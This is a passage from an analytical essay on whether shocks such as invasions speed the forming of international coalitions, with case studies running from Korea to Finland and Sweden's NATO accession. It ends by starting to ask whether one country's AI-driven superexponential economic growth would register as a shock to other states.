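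In the two weeks before the invasion, the network had 3,836 users in three groups. One supported NATO membership, one opposed it for traditional left-wing reasons such as pacifism, and one opposed it because of conspiracy theories. The researchers measured how often each group of opponents retweeted NATO's supporters, relative to how often its members retweeted each other. In the first week of the war, this ratio rose almost tenfold for the left-wing group and more than doubled for the conspiracy group, though most of the conspiracy group's members stayed in their own cluster.

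Four of the researchers classified 504 popular tweets to see what the groups were arguing. The left-wing group joined NATO's supporters in condemning Russia and voiced less opposition to membership, but did not start to argue for joining. Its members also became less active. Only two of the eight Left Alliance politicians in the network before the invasion still appeared in the following week. Some of the new agreement may therefore have come from opponents keeping quiet. But silence on Twitter cannot explain the whole change, because support also rose steeply in surveys.

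### Did voters or leaders move first?

Forsberg says the Finnish public changed its mind first, followed by Finnish leaders, Swedish leaders and finally Swedish voters. Experts who had imagined the two countries joining had expected the reverse order. A summary published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences likewise says Finland's parties changed course under heavy public pressure, which was unusual in a country that tends to trust its leaders on foreign policy.

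Before the invasion, only two Finnish parties, with 48 of the 200 seats in parliament, favoured membership. In May, 188 members voted to apply and eight voted against.

Finland's leaders may have been readier to join NATO than they appeared. OSW reports that the president and prime minister unofficially accepted the need to join fairly early, but did not say so openly because they wanted the change to come from the public. *Between NATO and Non-Alignment* (Glassner and Fuchshuber, 2023), a study of government papers, speeches and parliamentary debates from 2016 onwards, concludes that most of the political elite already regarded membership as a legitimate option. There was no public majority for joining until February 2022. Once there was, the leaders could act on it within weeks, faster than a government starting from nothing could have done, because they did not have to invent the policy.

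### Why the wars of 2008 and 2014 had less effect

Neither Finland nor Sweden applied to join NATO after Russia sent troops into Georgia in 2008 or Ukraine in 2014. Weckman suggests that the war in Georgia seemed distant to Finns. The annexation of Crimea worried them more, but support for membership soon fell again, probably because the conflict in Ukraine dragged on and people paid less attention to it. Swedish support also rose and then fell, from 29 percent in 2013 to 38 percent in 2015 and back to 29 percent by 2017, according to *Sweden, Finland, and the Meaning of Alliance Membership* (Elgin and Lanoszka, 2023).

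The 2022 invasion was much larger, and Forsberg says it reminded Finns of the Soviet attack on their own country in 1939. Russia's December 2021 demand had also undermined Finland's earlier policy. Finnish governments had kept the option of joining NATO as a warning to Russia, and assumed they didn't need to use it so long as Russia accepted their right to join. Forsberg doubts that opinion would have shifted so far without the December demand, or if Russia had carried out only a limited operation.

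Elgin and Lanoszka think the governments may also have learned from Ukraine that NATO protects only its members. Under Article 5 of its treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and Ukraine was only a partner. Elgin and Lanoszka acknowledge that governments could have drawn the same conclusion in 2014. They infer that the shock has to be very great, though they cannot say how great.

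Russia's annexation of Crimea is a useful comparison because it was public and broke a recognised border but involved little bloodshed. Under theories of common knowledge and focal points, such an event should be enough to bring governments together, even without violence. Finnish and Swedish voters evidently needed something more, but there are too few cases to tell whether it was the killing, the size of the invasion or the threat to their own freedom to join NATO.

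### Why Finland moved first and Sweden followed

Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and public opinion changed sooner and further there than in Sweden. In April the government gave parliament a report on the country's security, which the parties could debate although it did not recommend joining NATO. A month later the president and prime minister said they supported membership.

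In early March Sweden's prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, was still rejecting membership, saying an application would destabilise the region. Non-alignment had long been part of her Social Democrats' programme. By mid-April, when she met Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin, Andersson was indicating that Sweden might apply if Finland did. The Social Democrats had planned to decide in late May or early June, but they moved the decision to 15 May to keep up with the Finns.

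OSW argues that Sweden's leaders would not have changed their policy without Finland's example. Finland was Sweden's closest military partner, and Sweden would otherwise have become the only non-aligned state on the Baltic Sea. Voters seem to have reasoned similarly. In March fewer than half of Swedes supported membership outright, but a clear majority supported it if Finland joined too.

Finland's choice also removed an old Swedish reason for staying out of NATO. Early in the Cold War, Swedish leaders feared that the Soviet Union would tighten its grip on Finland if Sweden joined. Once the Finns wanted to join, Sweden no longer protected them by staying out.

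In the joining game, a government that stays out gains and loses nothing. But Finland's move away from non-alignment made staying out worse for Sweden than it had been before. A shock can therefore spread from one government to the next, as it did when Sweden reacted to Finland's response to the invasion as well as to the invasion itself.

Both governments worried about the months between applying and gaining NATO's protection. Britain signed political declarations of solidarity with them, and the United States, France and Germany gave informal assurances. These promises lowered the risk of applying, much as an organiser's early protection does in the joining game.

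Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had also assured Niinistö that he would consider an application favourably. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Turkish Veto* (2023), such promises were crucial to Finland's willingness to risk antagonising Russia.

### How close the two countries already were to NATO

Elgin and Lanoszka show that before 2022 Finland and Sweden worked with NATO more closely than many treaty allies in history worked with each other. They use five signs of close military ties that the political scientist Alexander Korolev devised to study China and Russia.

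Finland and Sweden fell short on one of the five, a formal treaty. Their only written guarantee was the European Union's mutual assistance clause, which they evidently considered insufficient.

They did much better on the other four. Both joined NATO's Partnership for Peace, a programme for non-members, in 1994 and consulted the alliance regularly from then on. In 2016 their leaders attended summit sessions that NATO normally reserves for members. Both countries bought major weapons from NATO members. Finland bought 62 American F/A-18 fighters in the 1990s and decided in late 2021 to order 64 F-35s. Sweden agreed in 2018 to buy Patriot air defence missiles.

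Joint exercises had become more ambitious after 2014. In 2018 both countries sent troops to Trident Juncture, in which more than 40,000 soldiers practised responding to an attack on a NATO member. Sweden had also ratified an agreement in 2016 that made it easier to host NATO forces. The fifth sign is mutual trust, and Elgin and Lanoszka find no serious disputes that would have undermined it.

For comparison, Germany and Austria-Hungary had a treaty before the First World War, but they had no common war plans and rarely exercised together.

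Membership gave Finland and Sweden the Article 5 guarantee, a vote in NATO's council and a part in its joint defence planning, none of which cooperation could provide. NATO's planners, who previously had to guess whether the two countries would help defend the Baltic states, could now rely on their help.

Elgin and Lanoszka argue that these practical gains don't fully explain why the countries waited until 2022 or why they then joined. In their view, staying outside alliances had become part of Finland's and Sweden's national identities. Governments had been reluctant to disturb those identities even as they drew closer to NATO, and only a very large shock could change them.

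This would explain why cooperation grew steadily while support for membership barely moved. But Elgin and Lanoszka also mention a simpler explanation. Each country was getting many of NATO's benefits without its obligations, and Finland could threaten to join if Russia became more aggressive. A government that weighed only the advantages and drawbacks of membership might also have waited until the invasion changed them. Identity seems to matter more in Sweden, whose governing party had built its reputation partly on non-alignment.

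Prior cooperation did make NATO's own procedures faster. New members normally spend years in a preparatory programme called the Membership Action Plan. NATO invited Montenegro into it in December 2009 and admitted the country in June 2017. Finland and Sweden skipped the programme because they already met the political and military requirements. NATO invited them to join on 29 June 2022 and finished accession talks on 4 July. The allies signed the accession protocols on 5 July, six days after the invitation, whereas Montenegro waited 169 days between the same two steps.

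### Why every member had to agree

Article 10 of NATO's founding treaty requires unanimous agreement to invite a new country, so any member can block the invitation. After the invitation, any member can still block accession by refusing to consent to the accession protocol. Every member must consent because the protocol changes the treaty, in effect committing each of them to help defend one more country.

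After the members sign the protocol, each ratifies it under its own law and notifies the United States, which keeps the treaty. NATO's secretary general then invites the applicant to accede. The applicant becomes a member on the day it deposits its signed acceptance in Washington.

Ratification rules differ between countries, and several governments hurried. Canada and Denmark ratified on the day they signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty*. British law normally gives Parliament 21 sitting days to examine a treaty. The House of Commons Library's *How do countries join NATO?* says the government waived this period and completed ratification on 8 July. The US Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority, approved both countries' membership by 95 votes to 1 on 3 August. By late September, less than three months after the signing, only Turkey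 and Hungary had not ratified.

### Turkey's two vetoes

Erdoğan announced his opposition on Friday 13 May, after Finland's leaders had declared support for joining and when Sweden was about to follow. He called the Nordic countries "guesthouses for terrorist organizations." His main complaint was about the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the EU and the United States also class as terrorist. Turkey accused Sweden of letting the PKK raise money and recruit there. It also wanted extraditions and an end to the restrictions on arms sales that followed its 2019 operation in northern Syria.

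The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives four possible motives for the veto. Erdoğan may have meant what he said about terrorism. He also faced an election in 2023, wanted to buy F-16 fighters from the United States and had reasons to please Russia, which supplied energy and financing. These motives are compatible, and we cannot tell how much each mattered. In a May discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the analyst Sinan Ülgen said that Turkey had no fundamental interest in keeping the two countries out. If he was right, Erdoğan was a holdout rather than a committed opponent of their membership.

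The *Trilateral Memorandum* (Türkiye, Finland and Sweden, 2022) ended the first veto 46 days after Erdoğan's announcement. Finland and Sweden promised not to support the YPG, a Syrian Kurdish militia that Turkey links to the PKK, or the preacher Fethullah Gülen's movement. They confirmed that no arms embargoes remained between the three countries, and agreed to handle Turkey's extradition requests quickly and thoroughly under the European Convention on Extradition.

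Some of these concessions required little of Finland and Sweden. The memorandum cites a Finnish criminal law in force since January and a Swedish terrorism law due to take effect three days later. Its reference to the European convention also left the Nordic courts able to refuse extraditions.

Turkey did not concede much either. In the memorandum it agreed only to support the invitation at the Madrid summit, and did not promise to ratify. By 4 July its foreign minister was threatening to block ratification if the two countries broke their promises, Business Standard reported. Turkey had already won concessions for supporting the invitation, and could now ask for more before ratifying.

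Sweden then changed its constitution so that it could outlaw support for terrorist organisations, which its earlier law had not covered. Swedish authorities deported two people over suspected links to the PKK and approved arms exports to Turkey for the first time since 2019. But the Supreme Court blocked extraditions. Protests further strained relations with Turkey, especially when a far-right activist burned a Koran outside the Turkish ambassador's residence in Stockholm. The memorandum did not mention Koran burnings, but Erdoğan made stopping them a further condition. Turkey suspended talks on 24 January 2023 and agreed to resume them almost a month later.

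By then Turkish officials were offering to approve Finland separately. Finland and Sweden had intended to join together, but Finland decided not to wait. Its parliament accepted NATO's treaty in advance by 184 votes to 7, before an April election, as The Local's *What now for Sweden as Finland gives early green light* explains. Separating the applications gave Finland NATO's security guarantee 338 days before Sweden. It also let Turkey approve Finland, about which it had fewer complaints, while keeping its veto over Sweden.

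Erdoğan agreed in July 2023, after his re-election, to move ahead with Sweden's membership, but he publicly tied parliament's approval to the F-16 sale. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO Enlargement to Sweden and Finland* (2024) reports that American officials insisted the two matters were separate. Twenty-nine US senators had already said they would not consider the sale until Turkey ratified, so both he and the senators were using it as leverage. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024, and the Biden administration then formally notified Congress of the sale, which looks like an exchange.

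### Hungary's delay

Hungary's demands were harder to identify. Its government mainly complained that Sweden and Finland had criticised its record on the rule of law. According to a letter from the British defence minister Goldie (2023), Hungary's foreign minister assured Britain in mid-2023 that his country did not intend to be the last to ratify, but it was, 34 days after Turkey. Shortly before the vote, Hungary reached a defence-industry agreement with Sweden that included the purchase of four Gripen fighters, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this may have helped.

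| | Turkey | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| What it wanted | Action against the PKK and related groups, extraditions, arms sales, F-16s | Apparently an end to criticism of its government |
| What it received | The memorandum, tougher Swedish terrorism laws, renewed arms exports, progress on the F-16 sale | A defence agreement with Sweden and four Gripens to buy |
| What it did not receive | The high-profile extraditions it had demanded | A clear change in how Sweden regarded its government |
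| Approved Finland | Day 399 | Day 396 |
| Approved Sweden | Day 698 | Day 732 |

Hungary took slightly longer than Turkey to approve Sweden, but its delay made much less difference. Turkey would have kept Sweden out until January 2024 whatever Hungary did, so Hungary could wait with little damage to its reputation. Hungary alone held up Sweden's entry by only about a month. A government that does not want to be the only one refusing can therefore delay while a more determined government is also refusing.

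### How much time the vetoes cost

The first 28 members had ratified by about 215 days after the invasion. Finland then waited roughly six more months and Sweden more than 17. Sweden therefore spent about 70 percent of the time between the invasion and its membership waiting for the holdouts. Finland's 273 days from signing the protocol to membership were unremarkable by past standards. Albania and Croatia needed 266 days in 2008–09, without any comparable shock. Montenegro took 382 days, North Macedonia 415 and Sweden 611.

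The invasion led Finland and Sweden to apply sooner and most members to ratify quickly, since alarmed governments could take these steps on their own. It gave Turkey and Hungary no similar reason to hurry, and it probably strengthened their bargaining position, because Finland and Sweden had publicly sided against Russia and could hardly withdraw their applications if the demands on them grew.

The wait was less dangerous because several powerful states had given the two countries assurances and much of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine. The lower danger also made the delay easier for the other members to tolerate. Until early 2023 the United States largely left the applicants to negotiate with Turkey themselves, partly because its officials feared that Turkey would make demands of the United States too, but the F-16 dispute later drew it into the negotiations.

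## Do fast coalitions need a shock, and is a shock enough?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led 28 of NATO's 30 members to ratify Finnish and Swedish membership quickly, but the other two bargained for months. Because a shock can prompt some governments to act quickly and not others, it matters what people mean when they say that coalitions need shocks. They may mean that a shock is necessary, and states never form coalitions quickly without one. They may mean that it is sufficient, and a large enough shock will produce a coalition quickly under any conditions. Or they may mean that it speeds up a coalition where other conditions already allow one, but does little where they don't.

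Let q be the chance that states with a common opponent make a costly joint commitment within six months. If a shock is necessary, q is zero without one. If a shock is sufficient, q is close to one after every shock. If a shock accelerates commitment, q can be above zero without a shock and rises after one, by an amount that depends on the other conditions.

We can't estimate q, the share of shocks that lead to a fast coalition, from a list of fast coalitions alone, because the list leaves out the shocks that led to nothing. Nine fast coalitions would put q at 75 percent if there had been 12 shocks, but at 1 percent if there had been 900. One fast coalition that formed without a shock would refute the claim that a shock is necessary, but testing whether shocks speed up coalitions requires comparing states in similar positions with and without a shock.

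Wolford (2015), in *Why Coalitions?*, finds that coalitions formed in about a quarter of the crises between states from 1946 to 2001. This suggests that a shock is not sufficient, even when war is a real possibility. The figure is only a rough guide, because a crisis can build up slowly and because Wolford counts a coalition only when two or more states threaten another with joint military action, which leaves out groups that only imposed sanctions.

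### Georgia, August 2008

Russian troops entered Georgia in force on 8 August 2008, after the Georgian army shelled the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region that Russia supported. Within five days the Russians had beaten the Georgian army and occupied towns well outside the disputed territory. On 26 August Russia recognised South Ossetia and a second region, Abkhazia, as independent states.

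The EU condemned Russia in statements and resolutions but imposed no sanctions, although Georgia had asked for "smart sanctions", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Timeline of EU sanctions* (2023). NATO suspended meetings of its joint council with Russia on 19 August. On 1 September, 24 days after the invasion, EU leaders postponed talks on a new partnership agreement with Russia, but by mid-November they had agreed to resume them. The EU also sent more than 200 unarmed monitors, who began work on 1 October. The United States promised Georgia $1 billion in aid and shelved a civil nuclear agreement with Russia. Hardly any of this burdened the governments concerned, so no coalition formed in the sense of a demanding joint commitment.

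Russia's invasion of Georgia was sudden, visible and violent, but responsibility for the war was less clear than in Kuwait. An inquiry commissioned by the EU concluded in 2009 that Georgia had started the open fighting, although Russia's response went far beyond self-defence. The war also ended before most governments had decided anything. France, which held the EU's presidency, brokered a ceasefire on 12 August, and its role as mediator left it badly placed to organise a coalition against Russia. The United States was the obvious organiser, but its army was in Iraq and Afghanistan. Georgia had ties to the United States and had already fought in its coalition in Iraq. About 2,000 Georgian soldiers were serving there when the war began, and American aircraft flew them home to defend their country. Henke reports that Washington had spent about $125 million on training and equipping Georgia's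 contingents for Iraq.

### Crimea and flight MH17

On 27 February 2014 soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, and on 18 March Russia annexed it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Sanctions timeline 2014-2018* (2016) describes three tiers of Western response: diplomatic measures, then sanctions on individuals and organisations, and finally economic sanctions. The economic sanctions cost both sides the most and were therefore the most controversial.

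The dates in the table come mainly from the EU Delegation to Russia's *EU restrictive measures in response to the crisis in Ukraine*.

| Date (2014) | EU decision or event | Days since 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Members suspend preparations for the G8 summit in Sochi | 4 |
| 17 March | Travel bans and asset freezes for 21 officials | 18 |
| 20 March | 12 more names; leaders ask the Commission to prepare broader economic sanctions | 21 |
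| 23 June | Ban on imports from Crimea | 116 |
| 16 July | Leaders agree to target companies and to stop new public lending to Russia | 139 |
| 17 July | A missile destroys flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine | 140 |
| 22 July | Ministers ask for final drafts of sanctions in four sectors | 145 |
| 29 July | Members agree on the economic sanctions | 152 |
| 1 August | Economic sanctions in force | 155 |

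The United States moved at a similar pace in the early weeks. It sanctioned 11 officials on 17 March, the day of the EU's first list (Gutterman and Grojec, 2018, *A Timeline Of All Russia-Related Sanctions*).

The package of late July restricted Russian state banks' access to European capital markets, banned arms trade with Russia, and banned the sale of goods with both civilian and military uses to military buyers. It also limited sales of advanced technology for the oil industry. The EU agreed on these sanctions almost five months after the seizure of Crimea, but only 12 days after the destruction of MH17, a Malaysian airliner flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. All 298 people on board died, and 196 of them were Dutch.

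How much the crash sped up the response is debatable, because EU leaders had already toughened their position the day before it. They had asked the European Investment Bank to suspend new financing in Russia and extended the sanctions to companies. Agence Europe's *EU to strengthen sanctions against Russia* (2014) reported that German Chancellor Angela Merkel described this as the end of the second level of sanctions and the beginning of the third. But according to The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees to Place Sanctions on Firms and Block Loans to Russia* (2014), the decision fell short of the economic measures sought by the United States and the more hawkish EU members.

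Official texts support both readings. The European Council (2014) presented the package in its statement of 29 July as carrying out the directions of 16 July, but also said that the killing of almost 300 civilians required an "urgent and determined response". A week earlier, ministers in the Council of the EU had agreed to "accelerate the preparation" of targeted measures that the leaders had already ordered. The crash most likely turned a gradual tightening into a quick one. The EU could respond in 12 days because the Commission had been working on economic sanctions since 20 March.

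The crash did this without revealing much about Russia's aims. No army crossed a new border that day, and a Dutch court later found that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The crash resembles the focusing events that Birkland studied, because it brought voters in the Netherlands and elsewhere grief and anger over a distant war. Any of the EU's 28 members could veto sanctions, so a change of mind among the more reluctant governments mattered more than greater resolve among the keen ones.

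EU members still protected their own interests. A EurActiv headline of 24 July, listed by European Sources Online, described the EU as seeking to "balance the pain" of sanctions. King's College London's *New EU sanctions on Russia in force from today* (2014) explains that the arms embargo applied only to new contracts. France could therefore keep its existing agreement to sell Russia two warships, which it did not cancel until 2015. The energy sanctions covered oil technology but not gas, on which several members depended.

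### The Red Sea, December 2023

In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea and said they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. On 19 November they landed a helicopter on the cargo ship *Galaxy Leader* and seized the vessel. Twenty-nine days later, on 18 December, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, announced a naval coalition called Operation Prosperity Guardian. He named nine partners, and within days the Pentagon said more than 20 countries had joined.

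Few of them contributed much. Spain, one of the nine, said it would not take part. France and Italy kept their warships under national command. Norway and the Netherlands offered about a dozen staff officers between them, and some members did not want their names published. Bahrain was the only Arab state to join openly, although Egypt was losing income from the Suez Canal. The United States and Britain began bombing Houthi positions on 12 January 2024, and the EU launched a separate, purely defensive naval mission on 19 February. The Houthi attacks continued, and in early 2024 trade through the canal fell to about half its level a year earlier.

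The coalition formed quickly because joining it required little. American destroyers were already shooting down missiles in the area, and a multinational naval partnership based in Bahrain had set up a Red Sea task force in 2022. The joining game may explain why most contributions stayed small. Safe shipping lanes benefit every trading country, including those that don't help protect them, so f, the gain to a state that stays out, is almost as large as b. With b = 2 and f = 1.8, a state that risks its ships at c = 3 joins only if it is at least 94 percent sure of success. If it can earn the same American goodwill by sending two officers, at c = 0.1, it needs to be only 33 percent sure. Many Arab governments also had a political reason to stay away, since their citizens would have seen the operation as help for Israel.

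### Iraq, 2003

Iraq launched no new attack before the American invasion of 2003. President George W. Bush opened his public case for action at the United Nations on 12 September 2002, and the invasion began 189 days later, on 20 March 2003. His father's coalition took only three weeks less, with 168 days between the invasion of Kuwait and the first air raids.

The 2003 coalition was nominally the larger one. Henke counts 48 nations that offered political, military or logistical support, 38 of which sent ground troops at some point between 2003 and 2011. But the invading troops came almost entirely from the United States, Britain, Australia and Poland. France and Germany opposed the war, and the Security Council never authorised it.

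Turkey's refusal did the most military damage. The Americans wanted to send a division and its supporting forces, about 60,000 troops, through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north. They offered a choice between a $4 billion grant and a $34 billion loan at half the market interest rate. They also offered $2 billion in military aid, $1 billion of oil from Turkey's allies in the region and easier access to the American market for Turkish goods. Turkey's parliament rejected the plan on 1 March. Turkey had cooperated in 1990 for a package of similar size, so the offer cannot explain why it refused this time.

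Among three American allies, South Korea later sent a sizeable contingent, while Germany and Turkey resisted American pressure. Daniel Baltrusaitis, whose book compares the three, stresses the influence of domestic politics, according to Lynne Rienner Publishers.

The two wars against Iraq are useful to compare because the organiser, the opponent and the region were the same. In 1990–91 other governments covered most of the war's extra cost for the United States, and several Arab states supplied troops. In the first years of the war that began in 2003, the United States spent an estimated $1.5 billion on its partners, and no Arab army took part in the invasion. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait seems to have affected what members contributed much more than how quickly the United States could go to war. However, the two wars also had different aims. The 1991 coalition fought to restore a border, while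 the 2003 coalition invaded Iraq to overthrow its government, which many states would have opposed after any shock.

If there was no shock before the Iraq war of 2003, the case is evidence that fast coalitions don't need one. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Americans far more willing to fight in the Middle East, and the coalition took 555 days rather than 189 if we count from that day. But the attacks had little effect on the states the United States was trying to recruit. Iraq had not carried them out, and they did not persuade France, Germany or Turkey that Iraq had become more dangerous.

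### How organisers recruit

The Korean War shows the same division between the organiser and everyone else. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Two days later the Security Council, which the Soviet Union was boycotting, recommended that members help South Korea, and American ground troops arrived on 1 July. *The Politics of Diplomacy* (Henke 2017), which draws on American archives, found that very few countries volunteered forces, despite the flagrant invasion, a determined organiser and UN approval.

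At first the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, wanted only units of at least 1,000 men who could reach Korea by themselves with supplies for 60 days. By August the Soviet Union was telling the world that the war lacked international support, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson decided that the number of participants mattered more than their military value. His department took over the recruiting and drew up "prospect lists" of countries to approach, based on what American embassies had learned about each government's wishes. Its officials were still working on such lists in February 1951, more than seven months after the invasion.

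Much of this recruiting was bargaining. Uruguay wanted American arms and Turkey wanted to join NATO. Colombia's president was a committed anticommunist, but Colombia added ground troops to its offer of a frigate only after Washington explained that it would cover the expense. South Africa announced that it would ground its squadron in Korea because it had not received modern jets, and then obtained aircraft at less than a tenth of their usual price. Excluding South Korea's army, the non-American contingents totaled about 39,500 soldiers at their peaks, compared with some 327,000 Americans. The shock brought the United States into the war within days, but most of its partners joined after months of negotiation.

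Henke also tested statistically which countries join. Her main dataset covers 41 coalitions that the United States initiated or led from 1990 to 2005, and she treats every country with armed forces as a possible member of each. For each country, she counted its treaties with the United States and the international organisations they both belonged to. She calls the total "diplomatic embeddedness".

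| Ties with the United States | Chance of joining | Chance of sending at least 100 troops |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (average) | 15% | 3% |
| 129 | 25% | 6% |
| 188 | 37% | 11% |

These estimates hold a country's other characteristics at their averages, including its wealth, its system of government and its trade with the United States. Henke argues that more ties give American officials more information about what a government wants and more favours to offer it. A formal alliance with the United States did not further raise a country's chance of joining, and in two of her three models it lowered that chance. This result compares allies with non-allies that are equally well connected. Because allies usually have many other ties, it does not mean that NATO members are unlikely to join.

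Her later research sorts the states that receive payments into three groups: those willing to fight but too poor to do so, those whose participation the organiser considers critical, and opportunists who see a chance to bargain. How much they receive seems to depend on how badly the organiser needs them. President Lyndon Johnson began recruiting partners for the Vietnam War in April 1964, without an invasion as clear-cut as the one in Korea. Six countries joined, and all except Australia and New Zealand received substantial payments. South Korea received about $1 billion in pay and allowances from 1965 to 1970.

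Wolford uses formal models in *The Politics of Military Coalitions* to reach a similar view. He argues that joining a coalition brings burdens and members disagree about how to share them, so the state that builds the coalition has to compensate its partners. It can offer them money or a share of the spoils, or change its strategy to suit them. It prefers partners who want the same things, because they need less compensation, but becomes less selective the more military strength a partner would add. About three-quarters of the coalitions in his data contain no states allied with each other, which fits Henke's finding that alliance treaties matter less than one might expect. Wolford also finds that coalitions of like-minded states tend to keep cooperating for longer after a victory.

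Neither researcher measured speed. All 41 coalitions Henke studied did form, so they can be used to explain who joins but not why some coalitions never form, and 36 of them operated under an organisation such as the UN or NATO. The two researchers' work is good evidence that a coalition needs an organiser with connections and something to offer, but it does not show how much a shock helps.

### The cases side by side

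Days in the table run from the event in the second column or, for Iraq, from Bush's UN speech. The veto column gives the number of states that could have blocked the main decision alone.

| Case | Shock | Organiser | Earlier plans and institutions | Side payments | Vetoes | Cost to members | Days to commitment | Days to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Invasion | United States | UN; American forces in Japan | Many | 5, one absent | High for the US | 2 (US); months for most others | 6 (US troops) |
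| Kuwait, 1990 | Invasion | United States | Central Command, draft plan, Saudi bases | Many | 5 on the Council; Saudi Arabia over its bases | High | 4 (sanctions); 119 (force) | 5 (first troops leave); 168 (air war) |
| Iraq, 2003 | No new one | United States | Forces and bases in the Gulf | Many | None over the war; Turkey over the northern route | High for a few | 130 (Britain announces its ground force) | 189 |
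| Georgia, 2008 | Invasion | None | EU and NATO | None | 27 | Very low | None | None |
| Crimea, 2014 | Seizure of territory | No single one | EU; drafting from day 21 | None | 28 | Moderate | 152 | 155 |
| MH17, 2014 | Loss of an airliner | No single one | Four months of drafting | None | 28 | Moderate | 12 | 15 |
| Ukraine, 2022 (reserve freeze) | Invasion | United States, with the European Commission | A winter of joint work on sanctions | None | 27 in the EU | Low at first | 2 | 4 |
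| Finland and Sweden, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | None; the applicants moved first | Decades of cooperation with NATO | Concessions to Turkey and Hungary | 30 | Low | 83 | 404 and 742 |
| Red Sea, 2023 | Capture of a ship | United States | Naval partnership, ships on the spot | None known | None | Very low for most | 29 | 29 |

Crimea and MH17 share a response, so the nine rows cover eight separate coalitions or failures. Every row except Iraq has a shock, but a shock was not enough in Georgia, where no substantial response followed. The invasion of Georgia was both sudden and violent, so neither quality separates the fast cases from the slow ones.

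The organiser column matches the speed of the response better. Where the United States organised a response to a shock, somebody made a commitment within a month. Where nobody organised, Finland and Sweden took 83 days to apply to NATO, the EU took 152 days to adopt economic sanctions over Crimea, and no commitment followed in Georgia's case. MH17 is an exception, because the EU acted in 12 days without one leading state. Every clear organiser in the column is also the United States, so the table cannot separate the effect of having an organiser from the effect of having the United States in that role, with its bases, money and network of treaties.

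Institutions existed in almost every case, so their presence alone explains little. The EU and NATO both existed when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, as they did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The cases differed in whether officials had already prepared a particular response. Many of the same governments needed five months for the 2014 sanctions against Russia but four days for the 2022 reserve freeze, which suggests that preparation helped. But the 2022 invasion was also far larger than the seizure of Crimea, and the earlier sanctions had given officials eight years of practice.

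Side payments appear where the organiser needed troops or territory from states that had doubts, but not in the freeze or in the Red Sea. A fast coalition can therefore manage without them if its members already want the outcome or risk very little.

Vetoes were less of an obstacle than one might expect. Any of the 27 EU members could have stopped the EU's part of the reserve freeze, and none did. All thirty NATO allies had a veto over Finland and Sweden joining, but only two used it to delay them. A veto causes delay when its holder wants something, and this is more likely to happen when more members have one.

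A measure that ranks low in the cost column can be quick and effective or quick and empty. Freezing Russia's reserves did little immediate harm to the members but a good deal to Russia, while sending two officers to the Red Sea operation did little harm to either side. In the last two columns, commitment and effect are close together for financial measures and furthest apart for Finland and Sweden, whose applications meant little militarily until the last parliament had voted.

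With so few cases, several explanations remain possible for each row. Georgia had no organiser, a confusing start to the war and a quick ceasefire, and any one of these might have been enough to prevent sanctions.

### Acceleration, and the case against it

On balance, the evidence favours the view that shocks speed up coalition-building. Georgia shows that a shock is not enough, as does Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, which drew no coalition. It is harder to rule out that a shock is necessary, because the one apparent exception, the 2003 Iraq coalition, came after the attacks of 2001 and attracted few states willing to fight. The strongest evidence that shocks speed things up is the downing of MH17. The governments, the opponent and the draft sanctions were the same on 18 July as on 16 July, but the pace picked up within a week.

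This view could explain any outcome, because whenever a shock produces no coalition, a defender can say that some other condition was missing. Testing it requires naming the conditions in advance, and the table suggests three: a state willing to organise and to bear much of the cost, a response that officials have already prepared, and no determined opponent among those whose consent is required. A shock that met all three and still produced nothing for months would count heavily against acceleration. None of the cases here fully fits that description. Korea comes closest, since the organiser acted at once and most of its partners did not, but nobody had prepared a plan for recruiting them.

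Iraq in 2003 would be the most damaging counterexample to the claim that fast coalitions need a shock. If its 48 supporters count as a coalition, a determined organiser built one in about the same time as in 1990 without a new attack, and shocks add little to speed. The objection fails if membership requires sending troops to the invasion or paying for it, because only a handful of countries did either. Its strength also depends on when the count begins. Bush chose the date of his speech and, within limits, the date of the war, so the 189 days between them partly reflect his own timetable. In August 1990 Saddam Hussein chose the starting date, and other governments had to respond with whatever they had ready.

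## Would one country pulling ahead through AI come as a shock to the others?

Historians can date every coalition described so far from an event such as an invasion or a speech, even if they disagree about which one. If a lead in AI made one country's economic and military capacity grow much faster than others', there might be no such event. The other countries would fall a little further behind each month, even if the leading country never crossed a border, broke a treaty or threatened anyone.

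### How a lead could widen by itself

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examines whether one country could pull ahead through AI. He leaves out possible military responses and treats his conclusions as tentative.

Under exponential growth, a lead keeps the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British and both grow by 3 percent a year, that ratio will be the same in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do nearly all human work, physical and intellectual. A country today can invest its output in more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AI and robots, it could build workers, whose output could be used to build still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded, which economists call superexponential growth.

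In the equation behind Davidson's charts, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. Its growth rate is k times its current size, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country's economy starts at 1.5 and another's at 1, with k = 0.02. At first they grow by 3 and 2 percent a year. The larger economy is 2.25 times the size of the smaller after 20 years, six times after 30 and 51 times after 33. A few months later the equation makes the larger economy infinite, so it can only describe growth before physical limits take hold.

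Davidson also explains the effect by measuring the lead in years. At 3 percent growth, a country with a 50 percent larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other's. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

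### Trade and copying

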